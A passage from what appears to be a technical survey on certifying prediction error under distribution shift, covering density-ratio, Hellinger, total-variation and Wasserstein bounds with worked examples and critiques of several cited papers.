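With known weights, a developer can also use the source data to certify a bound on excess risk, which is the chosen predictor's target risk minus that of the best predictor in the class. Suppose the developer chooses the predictor with the lowest weighted error from 1,000 candidates. Bernstein's inequality must hold for all 1,000 at once, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1000/δ). With B = 5, E_P[w²] = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin rises from 0.044 to 0.072. The best candidate's weighted error exceeds its target risk by at most 0.044, with probability at least 99%. The chosen predictor's excess risk is therefore at most 0.072 + 0.044 = 0.116, with probability at least 98%.

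Most research on excess risk under covariate shift asks a different question, which is how fast the excess risk can shrink as the sample grows. A minimax rate is the best speed that any method can guarantee in the worst case. Ma and colleagues derive such rates for predicting a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, with squared error as the loss. If the correct prediction rule is a linear combination of D known features, the noise variance is σ² and the density ratio is at most B, the excess risk is of the order of

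σ² · B · D / n

apart from a factor of ln n. No method can do better in general, so a source example is worth about 1/B of a target example. For this loss, the full distribution of outcomes given an input does not have to stay the same. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) assumes only that the average outcome does.

Kernel ridge regression, a standard method that penalises complicated functions, achieves these rates without weights. It needs only B, to set the strength of the penalty. Least squares with a fixed limit on complexity performs equally well without a shift but can fail under one. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which B grows as n^(2/3) and the error of this method stays above a positive constant, while the error of ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9). Weighting does help when the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment.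 For this case, Ma and colleagues cap the weights at √(n · E_P[w²]) and obtain nearly the same rate, with E_P[w²] in place of B.

Later work covers more methods and weaker conditions. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the rates to other losses, including some for classification. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies weighting for a family of kernel methods that includes ridge regression. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proves a convergence rate for the regression error when the weights are both unbounded and estimated, provided the density ratio and the regression function are smooth enough.

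Learning can succeed even where the density ratio is infinite, if nearby inputs have similar labels. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, by Kpotufe and Martinet, uses a transfer exponent γ to measure how well the source covers the target. A ball of radius r around any typical target input must have at least C · r^γ times as much probability under the source as under the target, where C is a constant and the largest distance between inputs is 1. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. If the target lies on a two-dimensional surface inside a four-dimensional source, the density ratio does not exist, but γ is 2.

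The exponent γ determines how many target labels the source data can replace. If the probability of each label changes at a limited rate across a two-dimensional target and γ = 2, then n source examples are as useful as about n^(2/3) target examples, apart from constants. For n = 10,000, that is 464. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can achieve a better rate, even if it knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled data would not improve the rate.

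Neither the transfer exponent γ nor the second moment is always the better measure. Ma and colleagues point out that two normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads can have a finite second moment and an infinite γ.

A proved rate shows how the error scales with n but not how large it is, so it is not a certificate. The constant in Kpotufe and Martinet's upper bound is unspecified and depends on eight properties of the distributions, including γ, which they say is unknown in practice. Ma and colleagues give explicit constants in one theorem, where the term corresponding to σ²BD/n has an extra factor of 80 ln n. With σ² = 0.25, B = 5, D = 10 and n = 10,000, σ²BD/n is 0.00125, but the theorem's term can be as large as 0.92, more than three times the noise variance. A second term depends on the complexity of the true function, which the developer does not know.

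## Bounds for every distribution within a divergence radius

A developer who cannot estimate the density ratio at each input can instead choose a single radius ρ and bound the risk for every distribution within that distance of the source distribution P. These distributions form a ball around P, and the highest risk among them is the worst-case risk. If the distance compares joint distributions of inputs and labels, the bound does not need to assume covariate shift or label shift, because a change in the labelling rule also counts toward the distance between P and Q.

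### Total variation

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. One such event is that the predictor is wrong, so for 0-1 loss

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because we can write such a loss as an average of 0-1 losses, one for each threshold it might exceed. The tumour network's error rose from 3.4% to 32.7%, so the total variation distance between the data from the old hospitals and the data from the harder new one is at least about 0.29.

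*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this bound to language models that may decline to answer a reasoning problem. It uses labelled source problems to choose a threshold for declining that keeps the expected rate of wrong answers at or below α. On a new family of problems, this rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two families. The guarantee holds on average over source samples, so the threshold from an unlucky sample can give a higher rate of wrong answers.

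### The Hellinger certificate

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a bound from the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H(P, Q)² = 1 − Σ √( p(z) · q(z) )

The sum is over all input-label pairs z. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no pair occurs in both.

The proof represents distributions as vectors. Let u be the vector of square roots of Q's probabilities, and v the same for P. Both have length 1 because their squared entries sum to 1, and their inner product is c = 1 − H². Let g = 1 − L be the predictor's score on each example, with mean m and variance V on the source. Multiplying each entry of v by the corresponding value of g gives a third vector, w. The inner product of w with v is m, with itself is m² + V, and with u is an unknown number x.

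1. The Gram matrix of the three vectors contains all their inner products. Its rows are (1, c, x), (c, 1, m) and (x, m, m² + V). Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative.
2. Multiplying out the determinant gives (x − cm)² ≤ (1 − c²)V, so x is at least cm − √((1 − c²)V).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, x² is at most m times the mean score on the target. The mean score on the target is therefore at least x²/m.

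Since the target risk is 1 minus the mean score on the target,

R_Q(f) ≤ 1 − ( cm − √((1 − c²)V) )² / m

For a ball of radius ρ, we set c = 1 − ρ². The bound holds only when the expression in the large brackets is at least zero, and it equals 1 when that expression is zero.

The formula needs only the radius and the mean and variance of the loss on source data, so a developer can apply it to a network of any size without access to its weights. The bound is smaller when the loss varies less. With a mean loss of 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.129 for 0-1 loss, which has a standard deviation of 0.22, and 0.097 for a loss with a standard deviation of 0.10.

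### The formula for error rates

For 0-1 loss with source error ε, the variance is ε(1 − ε). With s = √(1 − c²), the bound simplifies to

R_Q(f) ≤ ( c√ε + s√(1 − ε) )², provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε

The number s is also the largest total variation distance possible at a Hellinger distance of ρ, so the total variation bound for the same ball is ε + s. For ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, c is 0.99 and s is 0.141, so the Hellinger bound is 12.9% and the total variation bound is 19.1%.

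| Radius ρ | Source error 5%: Hellinger | Source error 5%: total variation | Source error 1%: Hellinger | Source error 1%: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 15.1% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 29.0% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% | 46.5% | 25.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 71.1% | 53.7% | 67.1% |

The bounds in the Hellinger column cannot be lowered without further information. For example, if every misclassified example is 2.6 times as common in the target as in the source, and every other example is 0.92 times as common, the Hellinger distance between the two is 0.1 and the predictor's error on the target is 12.9%.

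The developer still has to allow for sampling error in ε. Suppose the measured error is 5% on 10,000 source examples. With δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true source error to 6.5%, and the bound at ρ = 0.1 rises to 15.1%. An exact binomial calculation limits the source error to about 5.5%, which gives a bound of 13.7%.

Weber and colleagues' finite-sample formula omits this margin for the mean loss, so at ρ = 0 it returns the measured error. This looks like a slip, since their appendix contains what is needed for the correct formula. The omission makes the printed bound too low by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 3.6 percentage points for 2,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

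### Which distance gives the lower bound

Hellinger distance is the better choice when the developer has declared a Hellinger radius, but not for every shift. Total variation and squared Hellinger distance both belong to the f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio over the source. Another member is the χ²-divergence, which is the mean squared density ratio minus 1. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show for many f-divergences that finding the worst case reduces to a problem with only two outcomes. They use this for prediction sets, where the outcomes are that the set contains the true label or misses it. For error rates the outcomes are right and wrong, and the χ² version is

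R_Q(f) ≤ ε + √( χ² · ε(1 − ε) )

In the example of patches with crowded or sparse nuclei, we can compute all three distances exactly. The source error is 0.20.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Actual target error | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Total variation bound | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Hellinger bound | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| χ² bound | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Here the Hellinger bound is the highest of the three in both columns. All three are far above the actual error because they hold for every shift of the same size, including one that concentrates on the classifier's mistakes.

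### Experiments

Weber and colleagues certified an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs), a smaller network on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and language networks on Yelp reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They report the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at the scale of ImageNet. Earlier methods needed smooth losses or bounds on a network's gradients, which restricted them to small models.

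One experiment compared the certificates with actual errors under 100,000 random label shifts on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, generated by thinning out classes, removing them or adding unseen ones. The certificates held, but a clear gap separated the bounds from the actual errors. Random shifts rarely come close to the worst case, and the divergence ball also contains many distributions that are not label shifts.

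The certificates were much tighter on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where low digits are green and high digits red in the source. The classifier learned to rely on colour and failed when the colours were swapped. Weber and colleagues used targets that mix a share γ of source images with 1 − γ of swapped ones. Here c = √γ, so with no source errors the bound is 1 − γ. If the classifier also gets every swapped digit wrong, its actual error is 1 − γ too. The total variation bound is also 1 − γ, so this experiment shows that the worst case can occur but gives no reason to prefer Hellinger distance.

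They also compared their Hellinger bound with two certificates based on transport distance, which measures how far the inputs have to move. The data came from two bell-shaped clusters in two dimensions, and the shift moved every input by the same vector, so both distances had exact formulas. One transport certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound was considerably tighter and hardly depended on the architecture. The test covered only small networks and low-dimensional data with plenty of overlap, which favours Hellinger distance.

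Bounds that use a model's structure can be tighter. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) derives one for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and finds it significantly tighter than the Hellinger bound. The paper also criticises the Hellinger bound's validity condition for restricting it to small shifts. However, the condition excludes only shifts for which the bound would be uninformative, because the bound has already reached the maximum loss when the condition begins to fail.

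*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) extends the Hellinger certificate to language models that retrieve relevant examples before answering, and adds the missing sampling margin. Kang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a text overlaps with a reference answer. The bounds held and remained non-trivial up to ρ = 0.2. However, a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one, so a low bound on this loss does not limit how often the model is wrong. They also created the shifts by reweighting test examples and calculated the radius from the weights, which a developer would not know for a new customer.

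### Where the radius comes from

Past failures give some idea of the radius a developer would need. Cauchois and colleagues cite new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, built with the original procedures, on which error rates were 50–100% higher. An increase in error rate from 5% to 10% requires a Hellinger distance of at least 0.07. For the tumour network at the harder hospital, the distance must be at least 0.30. These are minimum values for past shifts, and the shift at the next hospital may be larger.

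Under covariate shift, the developer could in principle measure the distance from unlabelled images, because the distance between the input distributions equals the distance between the joint distributions. Without covariate shift, the input distance can be much smaller than the joint distance. For example, with the opposite label codes described earlier, the input distance is 0 and the joint distance is 1.

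Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data "largely an open problem", even under covariate shift. For total variation, Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. Suppose a procedure uses samples to compute an upper bound on the distance, and the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − α for all distributions. If the inputs are continuous, the procedure must return the trivial value 1 with probability at least 1 − α, even when source and target are identical. Because the samples never repeat a value, the procedure cannot rule out that the two distributions have no values in common.

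This holds for a single measurement and any sample size. It also rules out a useful upper bound on Hellinger distance, because any bound below 1 would imply a total variation distance below 1. The theorem does not apply to discrete inputs, but they can still require very large samples. With K possible values, even distinguishing identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3) examples. For a patient record with 40 yes-or-no fields, that is about 100 million.

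Lower bounds are much easier to obtain, because any event whose frequency differs between the samples gives one. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs them from a classifier that tells the two samples apart. If a classifier is right on 95% of inputs from each hospital, the total variation distance is at least 0.90 and the Hellinger distance at least 0.75, so the tumour network's certificate would be at least 93%. Unlabelled images can therefore refute a declared radius but cannot confirm it, as with a declared cap on the density ratio.

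Hore and Barber propose blurred total variation, a weaker distance that can be bounded from above using samples. It compares the two distributions after adding the same kind of random noise to both. With 5,000 inputs from each and 99% confidence, the upper bound is the measured blurred distance plus 0.03. In high dimensions, the measured distance can stay close to 1 even for identical distributions, unless the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

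Blurred distance also cannot replace total variation in the risk bound unless the developer assumes that nearby inputs have similar labels. In the earlier example, where odd points have label 0 and even points have label 1, enough noise makes the inputs almost indistinguishable, but the classifier that always outputs 0 is still wrong on every target point.

The risk bound can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves for transport balls that the radius needed for a valid risk bound is never larger than the radius needed to contain the true distribution. The difference can be large. For the tumour network, a Hellinger radius of 0.30 covers the error at the harder hospital, even if the images there are so distinctive that the actual distance is above 0.75. But the developer can calculate the 0.30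 only after measuring the target error. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible amount of future shift from data, using a method they describe as "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

### Shifts that would never occur

A ball includes every distribution within the radius, however implausible. Suppose the share of tumour patches rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes. The tumour network's error after this label shift is at most 6.1%, even if all its mistakes are on tumours. The Hellinger distance between the two class distributions is 0.325, and the certificate for that radius is 36.5%. The certificate is higher mostly because the ball also includes distributions that make misclassified patches more common within each class.

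*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for f-divergence balls. With 0-1 loss, the classifier with the lower source error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst cases are 100%. Suppose two tumour networks have the same source error, but one relies on stain colour and the other on cell shape. They receive the same certificate at every radius, although a new stain would probably harm only the first. A buyer therefore learns no more from comparing their certificates than from comparing their source errors.

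Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the ball being too wide, and propose restricting it with assumptions about the structure of the shift. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, replace the ball with distributions that a generative model can produce, which stay consistent with the source data but can include inputs absent from it. Training against these distributions improved performance on shifted data in their experiments. The developer would have to assume that the new hospital's distribution is among them to turn this into a certificate.

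### Many coordinates and disjoint supports

Like the mean squared density ratio, c is a product over independent measurements, so many small shifts add up to a large Hellinger distance. Suppose each measurement shifts by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01, which for a normally distributed measurement is a change in the mean of about 0.28 standard deviations. With ten measurements, c is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, and a source error of 5% gives a bound of 38%. With 100 measurements, c is 0.366, the total distance is about 0.80, and the bound is about 98%. The bound is the same even if the predictor uses only one of the measurements.

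If the source and target have no inputs in common, both distances equal 1 and both bounds are vacuous. A tiny change can cause this. Moving the odd points one step to the right gives a Hellinger distance of 1, the same as moving them a million steps. A scanner that adds a constant tint too faint for a pathologist to notice can have the same effect on images.

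## Bounds from transport distance and the condition on labels

Transport distance measures how far the images have moved, so a tint too faint to see counts as a small shift, even if it leaves the old and new hospitals with no images in common.

A transport plan pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the source inputs in the pairs follow P and the target inputs follow Q. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired inputs under any plan. In the example of odd and even points, every odd point moves one step to its even neighbour. If the 2,000 points span a line of length 1, W₁ is about 0.0005, while the Hellinger distance is 1. When each input is a single number, such as a blood test result, sorting two equal-sized samples and pairing them in order gives the best plan.

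For images, W₁ depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a tint changes every value by 1/255 in an image of 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each. The tint moves the image by 0.65 in Euclidean distance, but by only 0.004 if distance is the largest change in any one value. The second definition does not necessarily give a smaller upper bound on risk, because a model's output can change up to 166 times as fast per unit of that distance.

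### From movement to risk

Let g(x) be the predictor's expected loss on inputs equal to x. Under covariate shift, g is the same function at both hospitals. The source risk is its average over P and the target risk is its average over Q. For any transport plan, the risk gap is therefore the average of g(x′) − g(x) over the pairs. If g has Lipschitz constant G, this average is at most G times the average distance, and the best plan gives

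R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + G · W₁(P, Q)

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality implies that this inequality is the best possible given only G and W₁. The duality states that W₁(P, Q) equals the largest value of E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] over all functions φ with Lipschitz constant at most 1. So for any P and Q, some function with Lipschitz constant G has an average exactly G · W₁(P, Q) higher under Q than under P.

Bounding the error rate takes an extra step, because 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The usual substitute is a margin loss, which is 1 if the correct class does not have the highest score, 0 if it leads by at least m, and linear in between. Margin loss is never below 0-1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. For example, if the lead changes by at most 2 per unit of movement and m is 0.5, the loss on an image with a fixed label changes by at most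 4 per unit. If the average margin loss on the source is 6% and W₁ is 0.02, the bound on the target error rate is 6% + 4 × 0.02 = 14%, provided that G is also at most 4.

### The missing condition on labels

That condition can fail even when the model is Lipschitz. The expected loss g(x) changes with x because both the prediction and the distribution of labels change, and a Lipschitz constant for the model limits only the change in the prediction.

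Gokavarapu and colleagues overlook the second reason in their certificate. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the predictor, and L_ℓ the most the loss can change per unit change of the prediction. Their theorem states that under covariate shift, if W₁ between the input distributions is at most ρ, then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f

The proof must compare g(x) with g(x′). It averages both losses over the labels at x, but g(x′) is an average over the labels at x′. A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem is false as stated.

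Let the label be 1 exactly when x is above 0.5. The predictor always outputs 0, and the loss is |f(x) − y|, which here equals the 0-1 loss. The source has 99% of its probability spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and 1% spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. The target lies entirely between 0.5 and 0.6. To turn the source into the target, 99% of the probability has to move by 0.1 on average, so W₁ is 0.099. A constant predictor has L_f = 0, so the theorem bounds the target error by the source error of 1%, but the true target error is 100%.

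All the theorem's conditions hold in this example. The labelling rule is the same in both distributions, the loss has L_ℓ = 1, and ρ can be 0.099. The inputs also overlap. The density ratio is 100 between 0.5 and 0.6, so the density-ratio bound is 100 × 1% = 100%, which is correct.

Gokavarapu and colleagues note that risk can change greatly even when W₁ is small, and give an example in which all the labels change from 0 to 1. They conclude that a bound needs two conditions, covariate shift and a certified limit on sensitivity. The example given earlier in this section meets both. The error also affects their theorem for additive models (sums of one function per feature), which relies on the same lemma. Their worked example with a linear model avoids the error by giving each target point the label of the source point paired with it. This makes the inequality correct, but it is a different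 assumption from covariate shift. The error is in the version dated 6 February 2026.

### Two repairs

One repair is to assume a label-preserving shift instead of covariate shift. Each source example (x, y) becomes (x′, y), and the average distance between x and x′ is at most ρ. The loss on each example then rises by at most L_ℓ · L_f times the distance between x and x′, so Gokavarapu and colleagues' bound is valid however abruptly labels vary across inputs.

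However, ρ now has to cover the movement within each class, which can be much larger than W₁ between the inputs. In Zhao and colleagues' example of aligned features with opposite labels, W₁ between the inputs is 0, but a plan that keeps the labels has to move points by 0.5 on average. Unlabelled images can therefore show that a declared ρ is too small, but not that it is large enough. This repair suits a developer who knows what physically changes, for example from a scanner specification that limits how far the colours can drift.

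The other repair keeps covariate shift and limits how fast the labels change. Let κ be a constant such that the total variation distance between the label distributions at x and x′ is at most κ times the distance between x and x′. With a loss between 0 and 1, we can go from g(x) to g(x′) in two steps:

1. Change the prediction from f(x) to f(x′) but keep the labels of x. The expected loss changes by at most L_ℓ · L_f times the distance.
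2. Change the labels from those at x to those at x′ but keep the prediction. The expected loss changes by at most κ times the distance.

The slope of g is therefore at most L_ℓ · L_f + κ, and

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ · (L_ℓ · L_f + κ)

In the counterexample, the label jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, so no finite κ exists and the repaired theorem gives no bound. If the probability of label 1 instead rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6, then κ is 5 and the source error is 25.5%. The repaired bound is then 0.255 + 0.099 × 5 = 75%, which equals the target error. The original theorem would give a bound of 25.5%.

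The κ condition is also why this certificate does not contradict the impossibility theorems. If odd points have label 0, even points have label 1 and neighbours are 0.0005 apart, κ has to be 2,000. Multiplying this by a W₁ of 0.0005 gives a penalty of 1. A developer who declares κ = 10 gets a penalty of 0.005, but has assumed that labels do not alternate in this way.

Labelled source data can show that a value of κ is too small. In the counterexample, 10,000 source examples would include about 100 from above 0.5, all with label 1, next to thousands with label 0. If the source had no examples above 0.5, the data would not reveal the jump. When every input has a fixed label and inputs with different labels are at least s apart, κ can be 1/s, but this separation has to hold for target inputs too.

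### Measuring the label term

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, drop both covariate shift and the limit κ, and add a term for the labels instead. They take the transport plan with the smallest average distance between paired inputs, after adding a small entropy penalty that makes the plan unique. For each pair, they measure the W₁ distance between the label distribution at the source input and the one at the target input. Their bound is

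R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L_ℓ · L_f · S_X + M · S_Y

Here S_X is the transport cost of the inputs, S_Y is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs, and M is the most the loss can change per unit change in the label. The bound compares labels at paired inputs, so it remains well defined when source and target share no inputs. Zhao and colleagues' bound instead compares the two labelling rules at the same input, which Chen and Xia point out is arbitrary where only one distribution has any inputs.

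With no entropy penalty, the bound is exact in both versions of the example:

| | Labels jump at 0.5 | Label probability rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 1% | 25.5% |
| Bound of Gokavarapu and colleagues | 1% | 25.5% |
| Repaired bound with κ | none | 75% |
| Bound of Chen and Xia | 100% | 75% |
| Actual target error | 100% | 75% |

A large S_Y does not show that the new hospital labels its images differently, although Chen and Xia call S_Y a measure of concept shift. In the first version of the example, the labelling rule does not change, but S_Y is 0.99 because the plan pairs inputs that have different labels under that rule. Under covariate shift and the κ condition, with labels between 0 and 1, S_Y is at most κ · S_X, which leads back to the repaired bound.

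To estimate S_Y, Chen and Xia average the distance between the observed labels of paired examples. This requires target labels, which could be used to bound the target risk directly. Label noise also makes the estimate too high, which makes the bound more conservative. If each hospital mislabels a random 10% of its images, two paired images with the same true label have different recorded labels 18% of the time, so the estimate is 0.18 even when nothing has shifted.

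Chen and Xia's earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, reports a test on predicting how a mutation affects the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure. They trained a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and computed the bound for each of the other 179. The actual errors mostly lay just below the bounds, and the two penalty terms showed how much of each bound came from the inputs and how much from the labels. This breakdown is useful for diagnosing a failure after the labels have arrived, but the computed bound is not a certificate, because the guarantee for the estimated label term holds only above a sample size that the theorem does not specify. That guarantee also assumes the κ condition, which limits how fast label probabilities can change.

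### Using more than one slope

A Lipschitz bound applies the steepest slope found anywhere to every input. A dual certificate, the approach of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, looks at each source example separately. Assume a label-preserving shift with an average movement of at most ρ, and choose a price γ per unit of movement. For each source example, let φ_γ be the largest possible value of the loss after a move minus γ times the distance moved. However the shift moves an example, its new loss is at most φ_γ plus γ times the distance. Averaging over all examples gives

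R_Q(f) ≤ E_P[φ_γ(x, y)] + γρ

The inequality holds for every γ ≥ 0, so the developer can look for the γ that gives the lowest bound. It also applies directly to 0-1 loss. If an example is at distance s from the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong, φ_γ is the larger of 1 − γs and 0.

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of source images wrong, another 10% are 0.1 away from an error, and the remaining 85% are 1 away. With ρ = 0.02 and γ = 1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.02 = 16%. This is also the true worst case, because moving the 10% that are 0.1 away into error uses half the permitted average movement, and the other half is enough to move another 1% into error. For a γ fixed in advance, φ_γ lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 source examples and δ = 0.01, the bound rises to 17.5%, regardless of the number of features.

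The difficult part is finding the maximum for each example. If the search stops short of it, φ_γ is too low and the bound may be unsound. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of movement, and the weight γ on squared distance is at least K/2, the quantity to maximise is concave and gradient ascent finds its true maximum. The radius then limits the average squared distance, and the penalty γρ is at least Kρ/2. This argument does not apply to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, because their gradient can jump. For these networks, formal verification can supply a lower limit on s.

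*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proposes a bound that is easier to calculate. Let Δ(t) be the most that the loss on any example can rise when the example moves by at most t, and let C be the lowest concave function that is never below Δ. The average rise in loss is at most the average of C(t) over the movements t. Because C is concave, this is at most C of the average movement, so the worst-case risk exceeds the source risk by at most C(ρ). If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, C(ρ) is at most Lρ, so Chu's bound is never worse than the Lipschitz bound.

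In the example with 0-1 loss, some images are misclassified after a move of 0.1, so Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at that distance and C(t) is 10t up to t = 0.1. The bound is 5% + 20% = 25%, compared with 16% from the dual certificate. The bound is higher because it treats every image as if it were among the most vulnerable. Chu also proves a lower bound of 8.7% on the worst case in this example. The two results show how loose the certificate could be.

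For a deep network, Chu finds a concave function for each layer and combines them. The gain over a Lipschitz bound comes from layers whose response levels off. For example, tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so when its input moves by 4, a Lipschitz bound allows its output to change by 4, but the output can change by at most 1.93. The method also covers some losses that have no finite Lipschitz constant, such as the square root of the absolute error. For linear layers and ReLU units, however, the layer functions are the ordinary Lipschitz bounds, so they give no improvement for a network made only of these.

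Chu tested the method on 1,000 points of Madrid's road network. A small tanh network predicted the travel time to the city centre from a point's two coordinates. The concave certificate was well below the Lipschitz one at every radius tested. A third method multiplies the radius by the average gradient. Its estimate was sometimes too low, since it is only an approximation for small shifts. As the training loss fell, the network became more sensitive to its inputs, which raised all three values, so a predictor with a lower source risk can have a higher bound.

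Chu's framework also allows labels to change, and counts those changes as part of the distance. If changing a label counts as much as moving the input by c, label changes can alter a loss between 0 and 1 by at most 1/c per unit of this combined distance. The radius then has to cover changes in labels as well as inputs, so unlabelled images are not enough to measure it.

### Excess risk and robust training

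Transport distance also gives bounds on excess risk. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare ordinary training with two robust alternatives. They define W₁ between joint distributions of inputs and labels, and their Lipschitz constant L covers changes in both, so they need no separate condition on labels. But again, a developer cannot measure the distance without target labels.

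For ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the source sample, they prove

excess risk ≤ L · W₁ + (J_P − J_Q) + sampling term

where J_P and J_Q are the lowest risks that any predictor in the class can reach on the source and the target. The developer does not know J_Q. But the best target predictor's risk also changes by at most L · W₁ between the two distributions, so J_P − J_Q is at most L · W₁. The excess risk is therefore at most 2L · W₁ plus the sampling term.

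Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst-case risk within a transport ball of radius r. In its bound, the distance from the target to the nearest point of the ball replaces W₁, but there is an extra penalty that grows with r. Robust satisficing starts from a tolerated loss τ, slightly above the lowest achievable loss on the sample. It then picks the predictor whose risk exceeds τ by the smallest amount k per unit of transport distance. By construction, this predictor satisfies

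R_Q(f) ≤ τ + k · W₁(Q, sample)

for every distribution Q, and k is at most L.

Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the loss |1 − xz|, where the learner chooses x between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in the source. Ordinary training and DRO with r = 0.5 both give x = 1, which has no loss in the source. If z becomes 3 in the target, both have a loss of 2, which equals the bound for ordinary training. Robust satisficing with a tolerated loss of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 in the source and 0.2 in the target, where its bound is 1.4.

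Which method has the smaller bound depends on what the developer knows about the shift. DRO does better, up to sampling error, when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing does better when the developer knows the direction but underestimates the size by enough. If the developer knows the direction and does not underestimate the size, the theory gives no general ranking. Simulations of a shop ordering two products supported these comparisons.

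The sampling terms shrink as n^(−1/2) regardless of the number of features, which improves on earlier results for robust satisficing, but they are still large. One of them is 48 · L · D/√n, where D is the largest distance between any two examples. If L · D is 1 and n is 10,000, this term alone is 0.48, so the bound is not very informative for a loss between 0 and 1.

### Estimating W₁ from samples

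Under covariate shift and the κ condition, unlabelled images are enough to measure the shift. Gokavarapu and colleagues calculate W₁ between two samples, and note that a statement about the underlying distributions needs an upper confidence bound on the true distance. Duality supplies one. With N independent inputs from each distribution and a largest possible distance D between inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

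W₁(P, Q) ≤ measured W₁ + D · √( ln(1/δ) / N )

The proof uses the function φ whose averages under P and Q differ by W₁(P, Q). Its averages on the two samples can differ by at most the measured W₁, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this difference can fall below its expected value. For N = 10,000, D = 1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.021. Hore and Barber's theorem rules out such a bound for total variation, but it does not apply to W₁ because a small gap between disjoint distributions barely affects W₁.

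But the measured W₁ is itself too high on average, and in high dimension it is far too high. Suppose source and target are identical, and each of d features is uniform between 0 and 1. Let distance be the largest difference in any one feature, so that D is 1. Every input in one sample has to move at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other. The inputs within distance r of a given point fill at most (2r)^d of the space, and it follows that the measured W₁ is on average at least

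( d / (2(d + 1)) ) · N^(−1/d)

The true distance is zero in every row of this table:

| Features | Average measured W₁, 10,000 inputs from each | Average measured W₁, 1,000,000 inputs from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.007 | at most 0.0007 |
| 10 | at least 0.18 | at least 0.11 |
| 100 | at least 0.45 | at least 0.43 |

With 100 features and a total slope of 2, the penalty would be about 0.9 even with no shift. Halving the lower limit takes 1,024 times as many inputs with 10 features and about 10³⁰ times as many with 100. The problem is less severe for real images, which vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but the developer would have to establish how many.

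The same rate appears when a certificate requires a ball around the sample large enough to contain the distribution the sample came from. Chu illustrates this using the dimensions of the language model GPT-3, with 12,288 features and a billion examples. The factor N^(−1/d) is then 0.998, compared with 1 for a single example. A certificate for one fixed predictor can avoid this rate, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the predictor's source risk directly and the radius only has to cover the shift.

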